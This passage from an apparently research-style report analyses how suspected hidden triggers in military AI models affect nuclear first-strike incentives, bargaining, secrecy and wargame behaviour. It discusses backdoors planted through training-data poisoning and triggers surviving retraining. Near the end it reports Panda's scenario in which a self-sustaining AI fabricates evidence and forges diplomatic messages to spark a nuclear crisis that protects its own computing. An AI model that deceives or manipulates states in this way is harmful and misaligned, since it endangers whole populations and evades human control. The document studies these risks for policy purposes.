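If the government has a backup, perhaps older equipment that does not depend on the suspect model, *b* rises to 0.9. The loss from waiting is then 57.4, and waiting is again the better choice as long as the backup adds less than 2.6 to that loss. The added loss includes whatever the government gives up by switching, such as faster targeting.

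At these odds, waiting is better if *b* is above about 0.71, so leaders need only believe that their forces would work about five times in seven. A clean scan could give them that much confidence. In the earlier testing example, a clean result after a spy's warning left an 18% chance of a trigger. If any trigger were sure to work, *b* would be 0.82, which is above the threshold. On the same assumption, a flagged model, with a 47% chance of a trigger, would have a *b* of 0.53, which is too low to make waiting better.

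In this example, a backup has no such effect if leaders think war is more than 75% likely, because they would strike even with forces they trusted completely. The backup removes the extra pressure the trigger created but doesn't change the older reasons for striking first.

### Can a first strike finish before the trigger fires?

The case for early use depends on finishing the strike before the rival can interfere. A rival that sees the first missiles leave might activate the trigger at once. With *b* at 0.5, suspicion would stop favouring early use if the rival succeeded against as few as about one strike in five. The suspecting state would have to know how quickly the rival could detect a strike and send the signal, which is harder to learn than whether a trigger exists.

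A short, all-out attack has the best chance of finishing before the trigger holder acts. But if a frightened state used only a few nuclear weapons, as Acton expects, it would still need its forces afterwards. According to Press, the command system in such a campaign must follow the battle, track which weapons survive, send them new plans and assess the results, and leaders must still be able to negotiate. The trigger holder could interrupt any of this, so using a few weapons early would not protect the rest of the force.

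Press draws the more worrying conclusion from the same list that modest damage could persuade some states that their forces were about to become useless. These states, among which he counts Pakistan, North Korea and Russia, plan to use nuclear weapons to stop a conventional war they are losing, so they need more from their command systems than states that plan only to retaliate. In terms of the example, such a state might put *b* at 0.5 after an outage that another government would consider a nuisance.

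Failure might also be partial, since Acton expects a cyberattack to delay some parts of a nuclear force for longer than others. If half the missiles could still launch, the loss would be less than 100, and the state would gain less by using them early.

### How well leaders can judge the chance of war

In the main example, suspecting a disabling trigger changes the decision only if leaders put the chance of war between 67% and 75%. Below that range they would wait, and above it they would strike, whether or not they suspected a trigger. Officials do not seem able to estimate the chance of war precisely enough to tell 65% from 70%.

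*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partner countries. They made 63,130 estimates of how likely statements about international affairs were to be true. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The officials were overconfident in both cases, but more so about statements they thought likely to be true.

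If leaders judged the chance of war equally badly, their errors would favour early use. In every version of the main example with a disabling trigger, a leader who was 90% sure of an attack would strike, even though waiting would have been better if the true chance was 57%. That error of 33 percentage points is about four times the shift that the trigger caused in the threshold for striking. A suspected trigger might therefore do more harm by convincing leaders that the rival was about to attack than by changing what they expected of their own forces. But it would be weak evidence of an imminent attack if the saboteur could have planted it years earlier as a precaution.

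The survey is imperfect evidence about a crisis because the officials answered quickly, with nothing at stake, and most questions concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members outspend the rest of the world on defence. But the results were similar for questions about future events. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts, who turned out to be too cautious. Careful analysis may therefore correct overconfidence or even reverse it, though leaders with an hour to decide might not get any. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence, which suggests that a government could improve these judgements with brief training before a crisis.

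### Whether leaders weigh losses this way

Davis doubts that leaders would decide on a first strike by comparing expected losses. He and his colleagues wrote short stories that ended plausibly in a first strike, searched research on human reasoning for errors that might lead to one, and then organised the causes. Most of the paths to a strike involved desperation and fatalism. Davis acknowledges that nobody can validate such models against real cases, so they show how leaders might reason but offer little evidence of how often they would do so.

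One of his "dangerous ideas" is that total war is inevitable and imminent. For a leader who believes this, *w* is 1. Striking is then better than waiting in every example above with a disabling trigger, including the one where the forces are equally doubtful now and later and the one where any war is ruinous. This fatalism removes the restraint that doubt would otherwise provide, except where any use might fire a turning trigger and the government can ground the force.

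Davis also expects leaders to swing between best and worst cases. A leader who assumes that a strike would certainly work and that waiting would certainly mean failure has a threshold of 0.60. Another, worried that the missiles might not leave their silos, would never strike. The same intelligence report could produce either reaction, perhaps depending on which option the leader's advisers criticised first.

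He also finds some grounds for optimism. Political leaders are seldom overawed by technical military calculations. They often seek a range of advice, and they care enormously about avoiding the destruction of even a small part of their country. These habits might not survive the stress of a nuclear crisis, but if they did, they would make a leader slower to act on the difference between 60 and 63.

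The example also assumes that a government loses nothing if peace holds. Ellsberg noted that losses in a limited war, failing alliances or trouble at home could all make the absence of all-out war look worse to a government. In the border crisis, peace might mean giving up the province. If the government counts that as a loss of 20, the threshold with trusted forces falls from 0.75 to 0.67, the same drop the disabling trigger caused when peace carried no loss. With both the lost province and the trigger, it falls to 0.57. A state that is already losing a dispute is therefore the most likely to strike early when it suspects its forces are compromised.

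### When no bargain would hold

The analysis so far has treated the chance of war as fixed, but two governments in a dispute can try to reduce it by making a deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) works out when the advantage of striking first would make such a deal impossible.

Let the disputed province be worth 1 to each state. Call the suspecting state's chance of winning pf if it attacks first and ps if the rival does, and let cA and cB be what fighting would cost the two states. The suspecting state will not settle for a share smaller than pf − cA, because it could expect more from a surprise attack. For the same reason, the rival will not let it keep more than ps + cB. A stable deal has to fall between these two figures. None exists when

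pf − ps > cA + cB,

that is, when the advantage of striking first is greater than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. Both states would still prefer some deals to war, but neither could trust the other to keep them.

Suppose the suspecting state would win 60% of the time if it attacked first and 40% if the rival did, and that fighting would cost each side the equivalent of 15% of the province. Any deal that gives the suspecting state between 45% and 55% of the province is stable. If a trigger that works only when the rival attacks first cuts the 40% to 20%, the suspecting state still demands at least 45%, but the rival will concede no more than 35%, so no stable deal is left.

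If the trigger instead lowers the suspecting state's chances by 20 points whichever side attacks first, deals between 25% and 35% are stable. The range is as wide as before but has moved in the rival's favour. Doubt that weakens the state equally in both cases therefore leaves it with a worse settlement but no new reason to attack. This agrees with the strike-or-wait calculation, as does the result for a ruinous war. If the combined costs of fighting exceed the value of the province, no first-strike advantage can rule out a deal, because pf − ps cannot be greater than 1.

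Fearon thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of stable deals, making other problems, such as bluffing, harder to overcome, than that wars often begin because no stable deal exists. European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of attacking first in July 1914, but he finds no sign that these views made them think war was unavoidable. Military worries about striking first arose late in the crisis, and the political disadvantages of doing so weighed against them to the end.

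One of Fearon's reasons applies less well to hidden triggers. He remarks that it would have been surprising if the leaders of 1914 had thought their weapons made peace impossible, since they had lived at peace with the same weapons before. A government that has just learned of a trigger has no such experience. As far as it knows, the balance of forces has just changed, even if the trigger had been in place for years.

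Fearon believes that preventive motives, which arise from a gradual loss of power, have mattered more than preemptive ones. In his account, a declining state may attack because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. A government might reason this way if it thought each software update gave a rival access to more of its AI forces. It could then have a motive for early use without expecting an imminent attack, but it would also have time to stop installing the updates.

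His condition assumes that both states know the odds, but with a hidden trigger they probably would not. The rival knows whether it planted one but may be unsure that it will work, while the suspecting state has to guess whether there is a trigger and whether it will work.

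## How secrecy and rivalry between two states change the incentives

The chance of war depends partly on the rival, which is also deciding whether to strike the suspecting state or wait. The rival knows whether it planted a trigger, and usually has good reason to keep that secret.

### Fear of the other side's fear

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, analysed a "multiplier" effect, in which a small initial chance of surprise attack grows as each side worries about what the other fears. He asked whether this could happen to two rational players who both understood their predicament.

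The earlier border crisis example shows how one round might go. Suspecting a disabling trigger lowered the state's threshold for striking from a 75% chance of war to 67%. Suppose the rival learns of the suspicion but doesn't know how likely the state thinks war is, and treats every figure from 40% to 80% as equally plausible. Before the suspicion arose, the state would have struck only if its figure was above 75%, so the rival put the chance of being attacked at one in eight. Now the state would strike at any figure above 67%, so the rival puts the chance at one in three.

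The rival trusts its own forces, so a one-in-three chance is too low to make it strike, but it disperses its aircraft and raises its alert level. The suspecting state sees the aircraft move and raises its estimate of the chance of war from 60% to 70%. That is above its lowered threshold, so it strikes.

This can happen even if the rival never planted anything. Innocent and guilty rivals would both deny having a trigger, so a denial wouldn't distinguish between them. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an essay on Schelling's later book, quotes his account of a paradox that the physicist Leo Szilard pointed out. A state might want to give foreign spies immunity, since they may be the only people who can convince its enemy that it is not preparing a surprise attack. Spies would be less help with a hidden trigger. They can report that nobody is fuelling the missiles, but if they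 find no sign of a trigger, they may have missed it.

Reciprocal fear does not always end in war. Suppose each side raises its estimate of the danger by half as much as the other side just did. If one side's estimate rises 10 points, the other's rises 5, which adds another 2.5 to the first. The increases keep shrinking, and the first side's estimate levels off about 13 points above where it began. The estimates keep climbing only if an increase on one side, once the other has reacted, leads the first side to make a further increase at least as large.

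How strongly the two states respond depends partly on their warning systems. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling observes that such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse. For a given budget, guarding against one error generally makes the other more likely. A state that knows its rival is frightened will worry more about missing an attack, and so will accept more false alarms.

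A suspected compromise that would be an irritant in quiet times could be a serious danger once troops are moving. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) finds that cyber capabilities can calm an ordinary rivalry because they give leaders nonlethal options that look less threatening than conventional weapons. In an acute crisis, however, they create more room for mistakes, and feedback between the two sides can leave leaders with fewer and fewer choices.

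### Why the trigger holder keeps quiet

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, argue that nuclear weapons deter well partly because a state can reveal them and its enemy still cannot count on stopping them all. The Soviet Union was secretive about almost everything, yet it paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites watch its bases. Each superpower could judge roughly how much damage a war would do.

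Cyber operations tend to lose their value once the target knows about them. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A state that threatens a cyberattack in enough detail to be convincing also reveals what the target needs to fix, while a vague threat sounds like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. They compare it to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor, when Japan could not warn the United States of what it was able to do because the Americans would have dispersed their fleet.

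An example with the disputed province shows why this can cause a war. Suppose that striking first gives no advantage, each state would win half the time, and fighting would again do each side damage equivalent to 15% of the province. Both states would then prefer any deal that gives the suspecting state between 35% and 65% to war. Now suppose the rival has secretly planted a trigger that cuts the suspecting state's chance of winning to 10%. The rival will concede no more than 25%, but the suspecting state doesn't know about the trigger and still demands at least 35%, so each prefers war to any deal the other would accept.

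The rival could try to close this gap by revealing the trigger. If the other state believed the rival and could do nothing about the trigger, it would accept almost any offer. If it could repair the damage, the rival would lose its advantage and again have to concede at least 35%.

Gartzke and Lindsay allow for exceptions, such as implants in hardware that the target cannot reach in time. A hidden trigger in an AI model may come closer to this exception than ordinary malicious code, because engineers may be unable to find it or train it out. The rival would still have to prove that it had one. It could do so by shutting down a single radar for a minute, but the radar's logs might record the signal and let engineers block it.

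### Six outcomes of a compromise

The 2016 manuscript of Gartzke and Lindsay's paper, which appeared in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2017, contains a table of possible outcomes of a nuclear crisis. The outcome depends on whether anyone has compromised the target's nuclear command system, whether the target thinks it has found a compromise, and whether it can repair what it found.

| What the target finds | Not compromised | Compromised |
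|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence | War |
| A compromise it cannot repair | Bluff, or use it or lose it | Coercion, or use it or lose it |
| A compromise it repairs | Spiral | Spiral |

Deterrence holds when the system is sound and the target finds nothing, because both sides judge the balance of forces correctly. Gartzke and Lindsay expect this between states with strong network defences, but they are not very optimistic, given reports of CANOPY WING, an American programme to disrupt Soviet command.

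War becomes more likely when a state doesn't notice that its forces have been compromised, as in the province example. This may apply to the United States and North Korea. North Korea's arsenal is small enough that disabling its command system could greatly limit the damage if war came, so the United States would be tempted to prepare to do this. But North Korea, unaware that its deterrent no longer worked, would keep taking risks that depended on it, so the precaution would make war more likely.

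If the target finds a real compromise that it cannot repair, it learns that it is weaker than it thought, and the attacker can use this to extract concessions. Gartzke and Lindsay warn that such coercion works only briefly. Once the target has repaired its systems, it can go back on whatever it agreed to.

The target may also believe its AI forces are compromised when they aren't, either because it made a mistake or because the rival misled it. The rival can then win the same concessions by bluffing. In both cases, a target that is willing to take risks or desperate to avoid a loss may use its weapons before it loses them.

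Repairing the compromise restores the balance of forces, but the target now believes its rival was preparing to disarm it. Gartzke and Lindsay expect this belief to contribute to a spiral of hostility, whether or not the compromise was real.

The middle row applies to the suspecting state in the border crisis, but the state cannot tell which column does. If it suspected ordinary malicious code, its engineers would have a piece of software to examine. If it suspects a trigger in an AI model, it may have only an intelligence report and a scan that found nothing. A rival could therefore easily pretend to have planted a trigger, and the bluff would be hard to expose.

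The state may also not know which row of the table it is in. If engineers retrain a model and the trigger survives, leaders will think they have repaired the compromise and will bargain as though their forces worked. The rival will know that they don't, so the state will have moved to the cell marked "war".

### Whether an undetected trigger is worse than a suspected one

Most writing on the subject focuses on the risk that a target will discover an attack and rush to use its weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay think an attack that the target never notices is more dangerous, because a state that knows it is weaker may make concessions.

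Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, lists 21 ways that cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation. He judges that only one of them, the cyber commitment problem, could lead fully rational leaders to war, although two others might under further assumptions. He calls the use-it-or-lose-it response "not strictly a rational move", since bad military news and the prospect of retaliation should both make negotiation more attractive. The response becomes more likely when combined with other motives, such as "gambling for resurrection", in which a state that expects to lose makes a limited nuclear strike in the hope of frightening its enemy into stopping.

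The province example supports this up to a point. If the suspecting state thinks there is a 25% chance of a trigger, it expects to win 40% of the time and will settle for 25% of the province, which is the most the rival will concede. Any stronger suspicion also makes a deal possible. Moderate suspicion can therefore prevent a war that would have happened if the state had suspected nothing.

A clean scan can then prevent a deal by leading a state to bargain too hard. Leaders who saw a 50% chance of a trigger would settle for 15% of the province. In the earlier testing example, a clean result lowered that chance to about 18%, and they would then demand about 28% of the province. If the scan has missed a real trigger, there is no longer a deal that both sides would accept. In the strike-or-wait calculation, the same result made waiting the better choice because it reduced the fear that pushes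 a state to strike. That calculation held the chance of war fixed, so it left out the effect on bargaining.

The argument fails if the trigger works only when the rival attacks first. The suspecting state can then still expect to win half the time by striking first, so it keeps demanding 35%, however sure it is that a trigger exists. As with patience in the strike-or-wait calculation, suspicion makes the state willing to compromise only if the state also suspects the forces it would use today.

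A secret trigger is also less dangerous if its holder doubts that it will work. A rival that thought its trigger had an even chance of working would concede up to 45%, which leaves plenty of room for a deal with a state that suspected nothing. In this example, the rival has to be more than 75% confident before war becomes unavoidable. Such confidence should be rare, since nobody can test a trigger on the real target without risking its discovery. However, Lindsay lists overconfidence in a cyberattack as a separate path to escalation.

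Suspicion may also be far more common than successful sabotage. Lindsay stresses how hard it is to get into a nuclear command system, but Acton argues that a state can fear a compromise even if nobody has got in. Suppose an undetected compromise occurs in one crisis in 100 and raises the chance of war by 20 percentage points, while a suspected one occurs in one crisis in five and raises it by 2 points. Suspicion would then cause twice as many wars. Nobody knows the real figures, so Gartzke and Lindsay may be right about which situation is worse to be in but wrong about which causes more wars.

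A state that backs down may also be harder to deal with later. In what Lindsay calls "prior capitulation", it keeps its arsenal, repairs its command system and enters the next crisis more mistrustful. It has already accepted the risk that its rival will hack it again.

### The trigger holder's deadline

The trigger holder also has a use-it-or-lose-it problem, because the other state may find and close its access. Lindsay describes a "cyber effectiveness window" in wartime. The attacker's knowledge of enemy networks goes out of date as fighting damages those networks and the enemy switches to equipment and settings it has kept in reserve. The attacker may want to strike before the window closes.

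On the earlier figures, a rival with no trigger loses 60 if it strikes first and 80 if the other state does, so its threshold is 60/80, or 75%. Suppose a working trigger would reduce either loss by 20. If the rival is sure of keeping the trigger, its threshold falls to 40/60, or 67%. If it expects to lose the trigger by waiting, the threshold falls to 40/80, or 50%. In this example, the fear of losing access lowers the threshold more than the trigger itself does.

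The suspecting state's search for a trigger can therefore make its rival more dangerous. Once engineers begin scanning models and replacing software, the rival may conclude that it has only days left to act. If the engineers finish, the rival's threshold returns to 75%, so the risk is greatest during the repair. A quick or secret repair would be safer than a slow and visible one, though a state would find it hard to hide switching its air defences to older equipment.

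Routine updates set a similar deadline for the rival even if nobody suspects a compromise. The trigger may still work in a new version of the model, just as triggers survived retraining in *Sleeper Agents*, but the rival cannot be sure it will. The rival may be most tempted to act just before a planned upgrade, even if the upgrade has nothing to do with the dispute.

The same fragility can also encourage restraint. Lindsay notes that states hold back in cyberspace partly to preserve their access. A state whose trigger works only once has a similar reason not to use it in a minor dispute. A rival with triggers in several systems is hurt less by losing one. *Out of the Loop Again* reports that in wargames, a minority of the groups that held an exploit launched nuclear attacks.

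These pressures may also arise when the intruder is only spying. Lindsay points out that an intruder who wants to learn about a command system uses much the same methods as one who wants to disable it, and the target usually cannot tell the two apart. Stuxnet began as reconnaissance. The intruder might even want to confirm that the other side's deterrent works, which would normally be reassuring.

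Gartzke and Lindsay, and later Lindsay alone, regard a strong cyber power facing a weaker nuclear state as the most dangerous pairing. They assume that few states can get into a nuclear command system. AI could weaken that assumption if poisoning a model's training data turns out to be easier than breaking into a military network. Both sides might then be able to trigger backdoors in each other's models, and each would have a reason to act first.

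### Hubs, shared systems and shared models

The more of the enemy's force one trigger can reach, the more its holder can gain. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that earlier work overlooked this. In a network with a few large hubs and few routes between them, losing one hub can disable the whole network. A network of many small nodes with many routes between them keeps working after losing many nodes, but it costs more and is harder to control.

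Schneider considers this together with whether nuclear and conventional forces share the same systems. She distinguishes deliberate nuclear use, which is part of a strategy, from inadvertent use, which grows out of a conventional war without either side planning it. Accidental use happens without anyone deciding to use nuclear weapons.

| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
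|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems shared | Highest chance of inadvertent use | Highest chance of accidental use |
| Nuclear and conventional systems separate | Highest chance of deliberate use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

Deliberate use is most likely when nuclear forces have their own hubs, because an attacker can be fairly sure what it is hitting and how much damage it will do. If conventional forces use the same hubs, an enemy may attack them to win a conventional battle, and the victim may think its nuclear forces are the target. Many small shared nodes make a poor target, but they form a network so complicated that people may misunderstand its faults.

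These hypotheses concern which kind of danger is greatest in each network, not how large any danger is. Schneider supports them mainly by examining the parts of a nuclear force. Modern sensors are numerous and varied, so a cyberattack on one does little harm, but they feed a few data-processing centres. Command posts are scarce by design, because governments want few people able to order a launch. The worst case for deliberate use is a flaw inside many different weapons, which an attacker might introduce through a shared component such as a semiconductor. Schneider thinks this would take years and be extremely difficult, but an attacker who managed it might feel confident enough to strike first.

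Applying this to AI models is an inference, though Schneider comes close to it when she warns about buying large numbers of sensors from one vendor. If 1,000 drones run the same model, a single trigger could affect all of them. In this respect the model is a hub, even though the force looks like a network of many small nodes. Commanders who judged the force by the number of drones would overestimate how much of it would survive.

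Suppose each of five radar sites has a 10% chance of containing a trigger. If the sites use models from unrelated suppliers, the chance that all five are compromised is one in 100,000. If they share a model, the chance is one in ten, so the rival has much more to gain and the state that relies on the model has much more to fear. But the chance that at least one site is compromised is 41% with separate models and only 10% with a shared one. A state with separate models would therefore face more suspected compromises, though each would matter less.

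The type of trigger also matters, because a date would set off every copy of the model at once, while a pattern in a radar signal would have to reach each radar. If the same model sorted data for both air defence and missile warning, the force would belong in Schneider's cell for inadvertent use, because a rival that activated the trigger to help its bombers through would also blind the other state's nuclear warning system.

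Schneider considers attacks on trust in data both more likely and more dangerous than attempts to shut a system down. When operators do not understand how an algorithm reaches its results, a small manipulation may lead them to distrust everything it produces. Leaders might respond by putting forces on alert and delegating launch authority, which would make an accident more likely. Suspecting a trigger could have the same effect even if no one had manipulated the system.

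### When somebody else plants the evidence

A third party may also have created the suspicion deliberately. A catalytic war is a war between two nuclear-armed states that someone else deliberately starts or makes worse. Strategists have usually assumed this would be a smaller state, an ally or a terrorist group. Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* already listed "mischief-inspired" attack alongside false alarms and accidents. The third party may want only a crisis, for example to draw a powerful ally into its own dispute.

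A third party could plant a real trigger, but faking evidence of one would be much easier. It would require no access to the weapons, only a convincing document or a source trusted by the suspecting state's intelligence service. Engineers could not disprove the story by scanning the system and finding nothing. This matches the "bluff" cell in Gartzke and Lindsay's table, except that the state that appears to be bluffing does not know about the deception and so cannot call it off.

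Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, suggests that the third party could be an AI system that pays for its own computing and keeps itself running without human involvement. He thinks such systems are becoming plausible. In one of his scenarios, the system poses online as an independent analyst of a country's missiles and builds a reputation for accuracy. During a crisis, it publishes fabricated evidence that the country has moved its warheads to a forward base, and the other side raises its alert level. The system could just as easily claim that the country had sabotaged its neighbour's air-defence model.

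Panda presents these scenarios as possibilities that deserve study, and some need generous assumptions. The fake analyst would succeed only if the government it deceived was not using equally capable AI to check the evidence. The system would also need a motive. Panda suggests that two states competing to regulate advanced AI might threaten the computers the system runs on, so a crisis between the two states would be useful to it.

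Lindsay is sceptical of the older versions, in which a weak state or a group of hackers tricks two nuclear powers into war. Few actors can seriously damage a nuclear command system, so the culprit is easier to identify, and the trick would work only on gullible, impulsive leaders. His objection is weaker against faked evidence, which can be produced without the ability to damage a command system. Gartzke and Lindsay also expect a crisis to narrow the list of suspects. In the border crisis, that would leave one obvious suspect and make it easier to frame.

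The two governments might expose the fake by comparing their information, if the suspecting state were willing to reveal what it feared. But Panda also imagines an AI system breaking into a poorly secured communications network and forging messages between the two sides. The suspecting state might then doubt even a genuine denial.

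## Wargames and experiments on leaders' choices

Calculations about losses and bargains assume that leaders reason carefully. To find out how people might respond to a warning that their forces are compromised, researchers have put them in simulated crises and recorded their choices. In the largest of these studies, no team launched a nuclear attack when its only special problem was a flaw in its own nuclear command, but some of these teams gave launch authority to lower commanders or to machines.

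### A cabinet that cannot count on its launch orders

Schneider and colleagues ran their game from May 2018 to May 2020, mostly at American universities and military colleges but also in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and finally online. The 580 players formed 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", and its members chose posts such as head of state, defence minister and intelligence adviser.

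Our State and its neighbour, Other State, have equal forces, including nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up a revolt in a border region of Our State, mobilises its army and navy and declares the region its own. It says it will defend its territory by any means, including nuclear ones. In the second, Other State has invaded Our State and mobilised its nuclear forces, and is considering using them first. Every team was given the same second scenario, whatever it had done in the first.

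The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit against the rival's NC3, a vulnerability in its own, both, or neither. Teams with the vulnerability learned from an intelligence report that Other State had a cyber exploit with a high probability of success. The exploit would stop Our State from launching nuclear attacks for an unknown length of time, and it was "unclear how to mitigate" the problem. The players did not know where the flaw was and could not repair it. Teams with an exploit read almost the same description with the roles reversed.

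This is close to the border crisis, except that the flaw is an ordinary cyber vulnerability rather than a trigger in an AI model. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the vulnerability more powerful than they thought realistic. If players ignored a flaw this bad, they would probably ignore a lesser one.

Each team wrote a plan and ticked its choices on a form listing 16 actions, from diplomacy to nuclear attack. The players then individually answered questions about their reasons.

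### What the teams did

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with an exploit did.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Nuclear attack, scenario 2 | Teams in scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% | 24 |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% | 26 |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None | 23 |
| Neither | 28% | None | 24 |

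Alerts followed a similar pattern. In the first scenario, teams with only a vulnerability put their nuclear forces on alert no more often than teams with neither a vulnerability nor an exploit. In the second, they did so least often of the four groups. Almost 90% of the teams with an exploit went on alert, compared with 81% of all teams, so the rate among teams without an exploit must have been roughly 70%. Fear for their own command therefore did not push teams even as far as an alert.

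Only about eight teams attacked, five with just an exploit and three with both an exploit and the vulnerability. If having an exploit made no difference, the chance that all eight attackers would have had one is about 0.4%, so the exploit probably did matter. The evidence that the vulnerability restrained teams that also had an exploit is much weaker, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between their attack rates (21% and 11%) about three times in ten.

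The number of nuclear attacks also can't show whether a vulnerability alone restrained teams, because the teams with only a vulnerability and the teams with neither all launched none. The evidence that doubt restrained them therefore comes mostly from what the players said. Among players on the teams with only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained about nuclear use. One explained that the team "thought NC3 might be compromised", and another doubted that "our nuclear deterrence was real". No team wrote in its plan that fear about its own command was a reason for a nuclear attack.

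People do not always know why they made a choice, and these players had other reasons to hold back. One vulnerable team called firing nuclear weapons a "Rubicon we did not want to cross first". If a team would never strike first, we can learn little from its choices about how a less scrupulous team would weigh a hidden trigger.

Still, the players' explanations don't fit the use-it-or-lose-it argument well. Other State had not yet used its exploit, so Our State's weapons presumably still worked. Under the strike-or-wait calculation, a state in this position has more reason to strike early. Yet some players reasoned as if their weapons had already failed. One said the team had not attacked because it "didn't think we'd be able to" with the exploit in the rival's hands. People may not distinguish between forces that could fail later and forces that might fail today as sharply as the argument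 requires.

### Why they delegated instead of striking

Many of the vulnerable teams looked for ways to retaliate even if the rival used its exploit. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another wanted to protect its command system by making it autonomous. A third, which also had an exploit, authorized lower commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a "successful attack on our NC3", and planned to tell Other State that it had done so.

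The form had no box for pre-delegation or automation, so the teams had thought of these measures themselves. Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" adopted them, but don't report how many, or how much less often teams without a vulnerability did the same.

Delegation probably appealed to players because it seemed to solve the problem without starting a nuclear war. A first strike uses the weapons before they fail but gives up any chance of peace. Delegation keeps that chance and makes retaliation more likely to work, much as a backup system does in the strike-or-wait calculation. Its main drawback is a greater risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch, which players in a three-hour game would never experience. Some teams also thought delegation would deter the rival by making it less confident in its exploit.

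The instructions these teams wrote could be very dangerous, because a commander ordered to retaliate for a "successful attack on our NC3" would have to decide whether a lost connection meant an attack or a failed software update. One team with only a vulnerability went further and planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch if "we lose the war".

Such arrangements would also endanger a rival that did not intend to start a nuclear war. *Algorithmic Stability*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that a state countering an adversary's algorithms must avoid blinding the adversary and setting off a "dead hand" system. In the border crisis, the rival might use a disabling trigger to win a conventional battle, and an officer who could no longer reach the capital might respond with nuclear weapons.

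Early use includes committing to use force sooner, so these teams did move towards it. The game is evidence that suspicion leads to pre-delegation rather than directly to preemption. Schneider and colleagues therefore link vulnerabilities mainly to accidental nuclear use.

Some players preferred safer remedies. One said the vulnerability had encouraged both autonomy and "de-digitization", a return to older analogue equipment for nuclear command. Other teams planned to patch the flaw or demonstrate that their system could withstand an attack, although the researchers had told them they had no way to fix the flaw.

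### Cyberattack as a form of early use

Suspicion also gave some teams a reason to use their own exploit. One team that had an exploit and suspected a compromise wrote, "We must assume our NC3 system is compromised", and decided to attack the rival's NC3 to buy time. Other teams in the same position wanted to gain an advantage before the rival did.

The effect of vulnerability depended on how severe the crisis was. In the first scenario, 45% of the teams with only an exploit used it, about twice the share among teams that were also vulnerable. Some of the vulnerable teams apparently feared retaliation in kind. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those that were also vulnerable. That difference amounts to only a few teams, so it does not show that vulnerability made cyberattacks more likely, but the vulnerable teams were no longer more restrained.

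Players often described a cyberattack on NC3 as less escalatory than other options because it was covert. But the rival might see it as the start of a disarming strike, and some teams did intend it as part of one. Nineteen teams planned to combine the exploit with attacks on the rival's nuclear forces by other means, such as air strikes. Only four planned a counterforce campaign without a cyberattack on NC3, and the researchers had not given those four an exploit.

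The researchers had not expected players to be so confident. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability were equally uncertain, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams that had no exploit still included one in their plans. A real government might make the same mistake, assuming that its exploit will work and that it can fix its own vulnerability.

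### How far the result carries over

None of the 23 vulnerability-only teams in the second scenario launched a nuclear attack, but that is too few teams to rule out a dangerous effect. The result is compatible with a true attack rate of up to about 12%. If the true rate were 5%, which would be a very large danger in a real crisis, a group this size would still produce no attacks about 31% of the time.

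The vulnerability may also have had less effect because players doubted it. A team that assumed it could patch the flaw had little reason to hurry. Real leaders might be harder to reassure if their own engineers had searched for days without finding anything to fix.

Each scenario had only one move and no live opponent. Schneider and colleagues chose this design so that they could compare teams directly, and many plans included responses to possible reactions by Other State. But no team saw a radar go dark or the rival disperse its bombers after learning of the team's fears. The spiral that Schelling described needs at least two sides and several rounds. It is also hard to create deadline pressure if nothing happens when players wait.

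The two states in the game differed only in their cyber capabilities. Press and Lindsay worry most about a weak nuclear state facing a much stronger one, which the game did not test. Players did answer a survey question about how a stronger or weaker opponent would have changed their plans. For the first scenario, most answers suggested that an imbalance would have made a conventional attack more attractive, but the players were guessing about a game they had not played.

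About 71% of the players were American. They ranged from students to a former head of state, and 16% said they had nuclear expertise. They decided in groups, and one player who pushed for a nuclear attack reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive". In a government where one person can order a launch, there may be nobody who can overrule that person.

The game's largest gap for AI forces is that the flaw players faced could only disable nuclear command, so the game did not test how they would respond to a trigger that might turn weapons against their own side. It also gave no team reason to doubt its conventional forces, where AI is most common and an early strike seems most likely. In the second scenario, 85% of teams ordered air attacks, but Other State had already invaded, so this is not a sign of early use.

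The absence of preemption is stronger evidence against a push toward early use because the flaw was unrealistically powerful, but weaker evidence because there was no deadline. The finding on delegation may apply better to AI forces, because it requires only that leaders distrust their link to their weapons. A trigger in an AI model that routes orders would give them the same reason for distrust.

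### How a rival might see an automated threat

A state that automates retaliation hopes to influence its rival. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested how people respond when their country is threatened with automated retaliation. They surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 members of the UK Parliament in October 2024.

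Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and given NATO a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. They then read that Russia had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO if it did so. In one version, President Putin kept the final decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO attack, and Western intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. Each member of the public read one version, while the members of Parliament read both in random order.

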